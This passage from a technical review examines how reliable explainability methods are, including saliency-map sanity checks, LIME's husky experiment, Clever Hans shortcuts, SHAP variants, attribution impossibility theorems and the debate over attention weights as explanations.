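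Adebayo and colleagues explained part of the resemblance with a simple network that applies one 3×3 filter at every position in an image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. A pixel's gradient then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across an even patch of sky, so the map is flat there. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks. Nie and colleagues (2018) also found, in theoretical work, that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

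### Why a digit survives random weights

A small example shows a simpler cause of the mixed results. An image of a digit, 28 pixels by 28, might have 150 white pixels stored as 1 and 634 black pixels stored as 0. Multiplying each pixel by its own random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, leaves the black pixels at 0 and gives only the white ones a nonzero score. If the map shows the size of each score, the digit appears in uneven shades of grey, although the random numbers contained no information about it. A new set of random numbers would produce another picture of the same digit.

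The rank correlation between the two maps depends on whether the signs of the scores are kept. With absolute values, it is about 0.99 even though the order among the white pixels is random, because both maps rank all 634 black pixels below all 150 white ones. If the signs are kept, it averages 0, because a white pixel that scores high in one map is equally likely to score high or low in the other.

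Gradient times input does the same thing when the network's weights are random. Integrated Gradients does too in a linear model, where its formula reduces to (x − x̄) ⊙ w, or the image times the weights if the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by random numbers, and the photograph dominated that product too. The signed scores do respond to the network, but a heatmap of absolute values shows mainly the digit, so a viewer could mistake an untrained network's map for a sensible explanation.

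### Shifting the input and retraining without pixels

Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether attributions change when the network's behaviour does not. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer to cancel it out, so the adjusted network gave the same output for each shifted image as the original network gave for the unshifted one. For example, a pixel of value 0.2 that enters a neuron with a weight of 3 contributes 0.6 to the neuron's sum. Adding 1 to the pixel's value raises its contribution to 3.6, and lowering the neuron's offset by 3 cancels that increase.

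The gradient and Guided Backpropagation do not change, because every ReLU receives the same number as before. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, although it fails the model test. Gradient times input does change. If the neuron's sum is the output, this pixel's score rises from 0.6 to 3.6, and the score of a black pixel with the same weight rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores if its baseline is a black image that shifts with the data, but different scores if the baseline is fixed at zero.

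Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, returned to the idea of deleting important pixels and addressed the objection that altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They blanked out the highest-scoring pixels in all the training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered images. If a method had found the informative pixels, the new network should be less accurate than one trained on images with randomly chosen pixels blanked out.

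On ImageNet, a network trained with 90% of the pixels blanked out at random still reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random choice at finding informative pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did better than random choice. One squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much those maps vary.

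Retraining removes one problem but creates another, because the new network may rely on different evidence. If researchers blank out the dry grass that the original network used to identify gazelles, a new network could learn to recognize the animal itself and lose little accuracy. A faithful map of the original network, which highlights the grass, would then score poorly. The test measures which pixels carry information about the label, and these may not be the pixels the original network used.

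### The dispute over the randomization tests

Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the randomization tests. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed drawing a map for every possible label and making the labels compete for pixels, which removes pixels less relevant to the chosen label. They presented this as a simple fix that helps existing methods pass. Other researchers questioned what passing or failing the tests meant.

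Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounds the model test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may too, because random layers still preserve much of the picture. The two maps can therefore look alike even if the method responds to the weights. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single object in the centre, may have the same problem.

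They therefore devised tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. A third task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation produced visibly different maps for trained and random networks. When there were two objects, its maps for the trained networks highlighted the one relevant to the task.

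These results show that Guided Backpropagation is sensitive to a network's weights. The evidence is again mostly example maps judged by eye, although the tasks make clear what a correct map should highlight. The original finding still matters in practice, because someone looking at the bone X-ray map could not have told whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must respond to the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to show which method is better, because both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass it on suitable tasks.

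In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start from a contradiction between two kinds of test. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each with a blurred copy and measured how far the network's score fell. Zeiler and Fergus had covered parts of images for a similar purpose in 2013. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among a network's neurons layer by layer, did substantially better on this test than plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Yet both methods score badly on the model test.

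Part of the explanation is that the model test favors noisy maps. A method does well if the SSIM between its maps before and after randomization is low. Two maps of random speckle have very low SSIM, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble random noise, so the speckle that researchers had spent years trying to remove may have helped the plain gradient pass.

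The model test leaves much of the network intact when it randomizes only the layers near the output. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the random weights give the strong group a positive total. By a theorem in the paper, the weak group then has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer in a network with connections that skip over layers, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should not have changed much either.

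Several of the paper's researchers had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Binder and colleagues also concede that their blurring test uses partly implausible images, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues had raised in 2017. But the problem with SSIM follows from its formula and does not depend on the blurring test. Binder and colleagues recommend using the model test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also favour keeping the signs of the scores. Sundararajan and Taly had shown in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the test when the signs are kept.

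Passing the randomization test is therefore weaker evidence for gradients and Grad-CAM than it seems. Their maps respond to changes in the network, but that response could be partly noise, and the test does not show that the maps highlight the right pixels. Showing that requires cases where the right pixels are known, such as Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs or the artificial data of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

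## LIME, SHAP and the husky mistaken for a wolf

The gradient methods need access to a network's weights. LIME and SHAP, in their general forms, need only the model's outputs for given inputs, so they also work on models without gradients, such as decision trees, and on text and tables as well as photographs. The paper that introduced LIME also introduced an often-repeated example, in which a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it.

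### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain a photograph, LIME takes five steps:

1. Divide the photograph into segments, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
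2. Make many copies of it, each with a random selection of segments greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score for the category.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from the visible segments.

Suppose a photograph has only two segments, a dog and some snow, and a classifier gives these made-up scores for "wolf":

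| Visible segments | Score for "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Dog and snow | 0.9 |
| Snow only | 0.8 |
| Dog only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

The linear model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × dog reproduces all four scores, where each segment counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The explanation is the pair of coefficients, 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the dog. Real photographs have more segments and rarely fit this neatly, so LIME looks for the linear model g that minimizes the weighted error:

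Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the original model's score for an altered copy z, and z′ records which of the copy's segments are visible and which are hidden. D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also caps the number of segments in the explanation so that people can understand it. For text, it deletes words instead of greying out segments.

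Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that showing and hiding segments of an image cannot reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia. They also noted that a linear model may fit badly if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help people notice that a classifier relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, so they built one with that fault. They disclosed this in the paper, writing: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at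 the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. They saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority decided.

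| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise in mentions of snow is too large to be chance, even in so small a sample. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway, as 12 already had. Every participant also saw a bad classifier, so losing trust was always the right response. A tool that made people suspicious of good classifiers too would have produced the same fall from 10 to 3 in the number who trusted this one.

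The experiment also cannot show how often LIME exposes faults that nobody knows about. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the fault, so they knew what the explanation should highlight. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether people can use a correct explanation, but weak evidence that LIME's explanations are usually correct.

In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME identifies the words a classifier uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them to at most ten words per review so that the words each classifier used were known. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. This measure, recall, does not penalize explanations for including irrelevant words. The classifiers were also far simpler than a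 neural network that classifies images.

Another experiment used a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new collection of religious and atheist websites, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who had no machine learning expertise and asked them to mark words in the explanations that the classifier should ignore. Each sequence of participants took about 11 minutes to complete three rounds of deleting words and retraining. The resulting classifiers did much better on the websites, which the participants had never seen.

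People could also use the explanations to choose between this classifier and a version trained on cleaned data. A simpler explanation method helped them too, though LIME helped more. The experiment did not include a group that chose without explanations. Dinu and colleagues later modelled their Airbnb experiment on this design and added the placebo group it had lacked.

### How the example was retold

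Later accounts make the husky result sound like a discovery. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, a 2021 review, describes the study as showing that "the trained network" used snow to separate wolves from huskies. The description is accurate about the snow, but it does not indicate that the researchers had chosen the photographs to produce this result.

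*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes what it calls a real example, a military classifier that told friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. It presents the husky as "a similar case" and says an explainability technique "helped discover these issues". But researchers had planted the husky problem for students to find, and only the students discovered it.

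Two reviews are too few to establish how common this version is, but they show how a test of people can be retold as evidence about a tool. When the retelling omits that the fault was planted, the photograph seems to show LIME finding an unknown fault in a working classifier, which the experiment did not test.

### A fault that nobody planted

A case of the kind the retellings imply is well documented, but it involved a different method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep networks, and recognized horses well. When the researchers drew heatmaps with LRP, the maps for some horse photographs highlighted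 the lower left corner instead of the animal.

The corner contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that category. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures substantially lowered the classifier's score for "horse" but barely affected a neural network trained on the same collection. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

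Researchers use the term "Clever Hans" for any model that gets the right answer from an unintended cue. The name comes from a horse called Hans that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the faces of his questioners and could not answer when he could not see them.

The tag is stronger evidence for attribution methods than the husky, because the fault was unplanned and the altered photographs confirmed it independently of the heatmap. But in the same study, Lapuschkin and colleagues missed another fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The neural network had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly from the padding that the software added around photographs to make them square. The researchers found this only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups.

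### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows a rule from economics for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the inputs as the team and the model's output as the earnings. Imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and noting how much each one changes the output. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

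φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set of inputs that excludes input i. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3. Each symptom is first in half the orders, so its average contribution is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two contributions add up to the score of 2.

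Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. A missing input gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's value does not fall.

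LIME also explains an output as a sum, but its usual weights do not produce Shapley values, so by this theorem it must sometimes break one of the rules. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression does produce them if each altered copy with k of its n segments visible gets a weight of (n − 1)/[C(n, k) k (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments. With four segments, a copy with one or three visible gets a weight of 0.25 and a copy with two visible gets 0.125. LIME's weights are largest for the copies closest to the original. This version of SHAP, called Kernel SHAP, works with any model.

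The main argument for SHAP was therefore a theorem, though the paper also included pictures of handwritten digits and two small experiments. Lundberg and Lee told 30 people the rule for the sickness score and 52 people a similar rule for sharing a prize, then asked them to assign credit. The most common answers matched SHAP better than LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. Because the participants knew the exact rule, this was a better test than asking people whether a heatmap looks right. But it measured what people consider a fair division, which may not be what someone needs to know about a model.

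### One model, two sets of SHAP values

The theorem takes v(S) as given, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the missing values have to be filled in somehow. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that different ways of filling them in give different Shapley values for the same model, despite the uniqueness result.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how far apart the answers can be. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is a difference of ½ to attribute to the inputs.

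Conditional SHAP fills in a missing input with values that occur alongside the known inputs. If x₂ is known to be 1, it fills in 1 for x₁ as well. Interventional SHAP draws values from the data as a whole, regardless of the known inputs, so x₁ still averages ½.

| | Conditional SHAP | Interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | ½ | ½ |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | ½ |
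| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Credit to x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

In conditional SHAP, x₂ adds ½ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of ¼. This is half the credit, although the model never uses x₂. Interventional SHAP gives x₂ no credit. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but approximated it by assuming that the inputs were independent, which gives the interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and worried that others would "improve" the software by bringing it closer to the definition.

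Lundberg and Lee replied, with Chen and Janizek, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which argues that each version suits a different question. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model does, so an input the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success wants to learn about the biology, and uses a model only as a means to do so. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, conditional SHAP ranked more of those 40 near the top than the other version did.

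Their loan experiment is less informative. They set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average one by one, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That ranking was certain to do better, because in a linear model like theirs, an input's interventional value is exactly how much the model's score changes when that input is set to its average.

Chen and colleagues agree that the interventional version is better for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. That is harmless in the example, but a real model may behave erratically on such inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, since the conditional one requires a separate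 model of how the inputs are related. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) leaves the choice open, recommending interventional values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how informative an input is.

### Unstable and conflicting explanations

LIME's explanations also depend on choices that a reader may never see. LIME picks the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph can produce different explanations. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) studied the effect of the colour used to fill hidden segments. They used the husky photograph and a standard Inception network, which classified it as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. They then hid everything except the segment LIME had ranked highest. When they filled each hidden segment with its own average colour, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. When they used black instead, that fell to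 9%, and "Siberian husky" was the most likely label at 59%. Switching to black also reversed the order of the two most important segments in LIME's explanation.

Sokol and Flach doubted the original conclusion about snow because a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. However, they used a different network from the deliberately faulty classifier, whose behaviour on 60 photographs had already shown that it relied on snow. The filling problem would also tend to make LIME miss the influence of snow rather than show it falsely. It is a good reason to distrust LIME results that show a plain background as unimportant.

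Users who try several methods often get conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which inputs mattered most or whether an input counted for or against a decision.

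The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. Agreement was better on photographs divided into segments, where the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

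The two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as the two versions of SHAP do, so disagreement does not prove that either is wrong. But users seldom know what the method they are using measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier studies showing that someone who wants to mislead can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations.

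### Limits that no better software can remove

Some failures of attribution methods follow from the rules the methods obey. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that obey the completeness axiom and are linear, meaning that inputs that do not interact get the scores they would get separately.

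The difficulty arises even in a model with one input. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, an applicant's score is 0.6 and the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be the difference, 0.1, whether the score rises or falls as income increases near the applicant's level. An applicant who read the positive number as advice to earn more could lower their score by following it.

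Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Any sufficiently flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks, contains a model that combines any given attribution with any given behaviour near the input. If a user's rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to detect a certain behaviour 80% of the time, it will also raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model without that behaviour, which is no better than guessing. A plain gradient does not have this problem for very small changes to the input, because it measures exactly what those changes do.

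The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well each method could identify whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was about as good as chance, though the image test was severe because it concerned single pixels.

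SHAP was built to divide up the gap between a prediction and the average, not to forecast the effect of a small change, but people use it for such forecasts. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Correlated inputs create a further limit. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example with x₁ and x₂, two equally accurate models could rely on different members of the pair. A faithful ranking would then put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it could change whenever someone retrained the model. Leaving the two unranked would avoid this conflict but make the ranking incomplete.

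Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly, many times if necessary. To test whether a classifier relies on snow, a user could edit the photo to put the same husky on grass and run the classifier again. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari.

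## Attention weights shown as explanations

LIME and SHAP have to run a model many times to estimate how much each word matters. Attention weights need no extra runs, because a model that uses attention computes a weight for every word in its ordinary calculation. Researchers plotted these weights from the start, and by 2019 many papers presented the plots as explanations of what a model had done. Several groups then tested whether the plots did explain this, and reached conclusions that sound contradictory.

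### How a model computes attention

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention because earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. The new design kept a separate list, h_j, for each source word j and made a new mix of these lists for each word of the translation.

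To produce translated word i, a small network first gives every source word a score, e_ij. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each list by its weight and adds up the results to get c_i = Σ α_ij h_j, which helps determine the next word.

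A transformer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head calculates three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The score is the dot product of one position's query and another's key, and the head uses the resulting weights to mix the values.

A large attention weight does not guarantee that the word at that position mattered. The weight applies to the list h_j, not to the word, and in Bahdanau and colleagues' network each list carries information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position j. The weights are easy to read as an explanation because there is one for each word, they work like percentages, and the model uses them.

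### The pictures that set the habit

Bahdanau and colleagues printed four grids with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Brighter squares marked larger attention weights. Most of the bright squares lay along the diagonal, but where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", they ran backward, matching the reversed word order. Three of the four sentences were a random sample of medium-length test sentences, so the researchers had not simply picked the best. Anyone who knows both languages can also judge which words correspond and compare the grids with that judgment.

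Attention also improved translation quality, raising the score from 17.82 to 26.75 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Translation researchers therefore had good reason to adopt it whatever the grids looked like. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed similar grids beside reference alignments. A later tutorial, *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), reviewed the comparisons and concluded that attention matches word alignments only imperfectly.

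*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to photographs. Its network wrote captions, and for each word it assigned weights to a 14 × 14 grid of image regions. To display the weights, the researchers enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it, which produced a soft white glow over part of the photograph. The glow's smooth outline came from this enlarging and blurring. The grid cells also drew on large, overlapping patches of the image, so the glow could not show exactly which pixels had influenced the word.

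Xu and colleagues reported that the highlighted regions agreed very strongly with human intuition. They also used the maps to suggest why the model got some captions wrong, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand". Their benchmark scores measured the quality of the captions, not the accuracy of the maps, so the case for treating the maps as explanations depended on how plausible they looked.

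Transformers made attention harder to inspect. The larger version of BERT, a 2018 language model, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, a free tool that draws these patterns as lines between words. In one demonstration, the language model GPT-2 continued a story that began "The doctor asked the nurse a question". One head gave a large weight to "nurse" when the next word was "She", and more weight to "doctor" when it was "He". Vig suggested that the head might be a source of gender bias. The demonstration did not test whether switching the head off changed the story, so it showed that the attention pattern accompanied the bias but not that the head caused it.

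Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads in the smaller BERT. They took the word with the largest weight as each head's prediction, and scored these predictions on newspaper text that linguists had labelled for grammar. For comparison, they scored a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

| Grammatical relation | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
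|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The comparison makes this catalogue an evaluation as well as a demonstration. It shows that a few heads track particular relations closely and no head tracks grammar as a whole. But a head can match a grammatical relation without BERT's predictions depending on that head.

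The same study found large weights that hardly mattered. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the markers that BERT's input format places at the end of each passage, although an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Gradients showed that changing these weights barely affected the output. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to these markers when the relation it tracks is absent.

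### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They reasoned that if this were true, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions about a passage and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results concern the BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and represents each word as a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.

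"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The measure is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Even at 0.47, the rankings disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.84.

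Next they changed the weights without changing the rest of the trained model. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and found some for many texts. The original heatmap for one film review highlighted "waste", which seems a sensible reason to call a review negative. The new heatmap highlighted "was", and the model's output was still 0.01, or almost certainly negative.

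A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's output is the weighted sum of the values at two positions, 1.00 and 0.95:

| Weights | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.955 |

Swapping the weights reverses the heatmap but lowers the output by only 0.04, because the values are similar. If they were 1.00 and 0.10, the same swap would cut the output from 0.91 to 0.19. The values in a BiLSTM are often similar because each one blends information from the surrounding words. Jain and Wallace suspected that this blending was the cause, and the better agreement in the simpler model supports that explanation.

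In one clear exception, changing the weights did change the output when a model concluded from hospital discharge summaries that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think a few words in those summaries are such strong evidence that a model has to give them weight.

They acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Low agreement with gradients is also weaker evidence than it seems, because attention is not unusual in disagreeing with other attribution methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) found little correlation among a range of these methods.

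### Erasing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify which of the lists of numbers entering the attention layer matter most to the output. This is an easier test than whether the weights identify important words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. The researchers set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's answer changed.

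In models that assign weights to whole sentences, erasing the most heavily weighted sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the answer. That may be because the evidence was spread out, as when several sentences in a question mention sport.

The researchers then erased items in order of attention weight until the model's answer changed, and compared this with other orders. Attention usually did better than a random order. But in every model that blended information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without blending, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which is milder than Jain and Wallace's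 title but points to the same cause.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted these into a trained model, separately for each text. No model had learned to produce them, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider them a rival explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all. They retrained the models with equal weights for every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On two news datasets the score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This result removes some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, since shuffling weights that a model doesn't need is bound to have little effect. It also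 implies that heatmaps from such models were never informative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a fairer version of the altered-weights test by training whole new models to imitate the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. On film reviews, one imitator scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though its weights were substantially different. The weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested they could, but a model could still make similar predictions with a different heatmap.

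Last, they tested whether the weights carried useful information. They took a simple network that processes each word in isolation and made it use weights from elsewhere.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Original model's weights | Imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
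| Whole film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they were not arbitrary. The imitators' weights were much worse on three of the four, although the diabetes comparison is weaker evidence because that imitator already classified less well than the original. But the test, like retraining on images with pixels removed, shows which words are informative about the label, not which ones the original model relied on.

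### What counts as an explanation

"Attention is not Explanation", by Jain and Wallace, and "Attention is not not Explanation", by Wiegreffe and Pinter, have mostly compatible findings despite their titles. Both papers report that a model can reach the same prediction with different attention weights. Jain and Wallace took an explanation to be a faithful account of which words were responsible for the prediction, and argued that two incompatible heatmaps could not both be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers an explanation, though not the only one, and that under some definitions an explanation need only be plausible. But they agreed that anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious.

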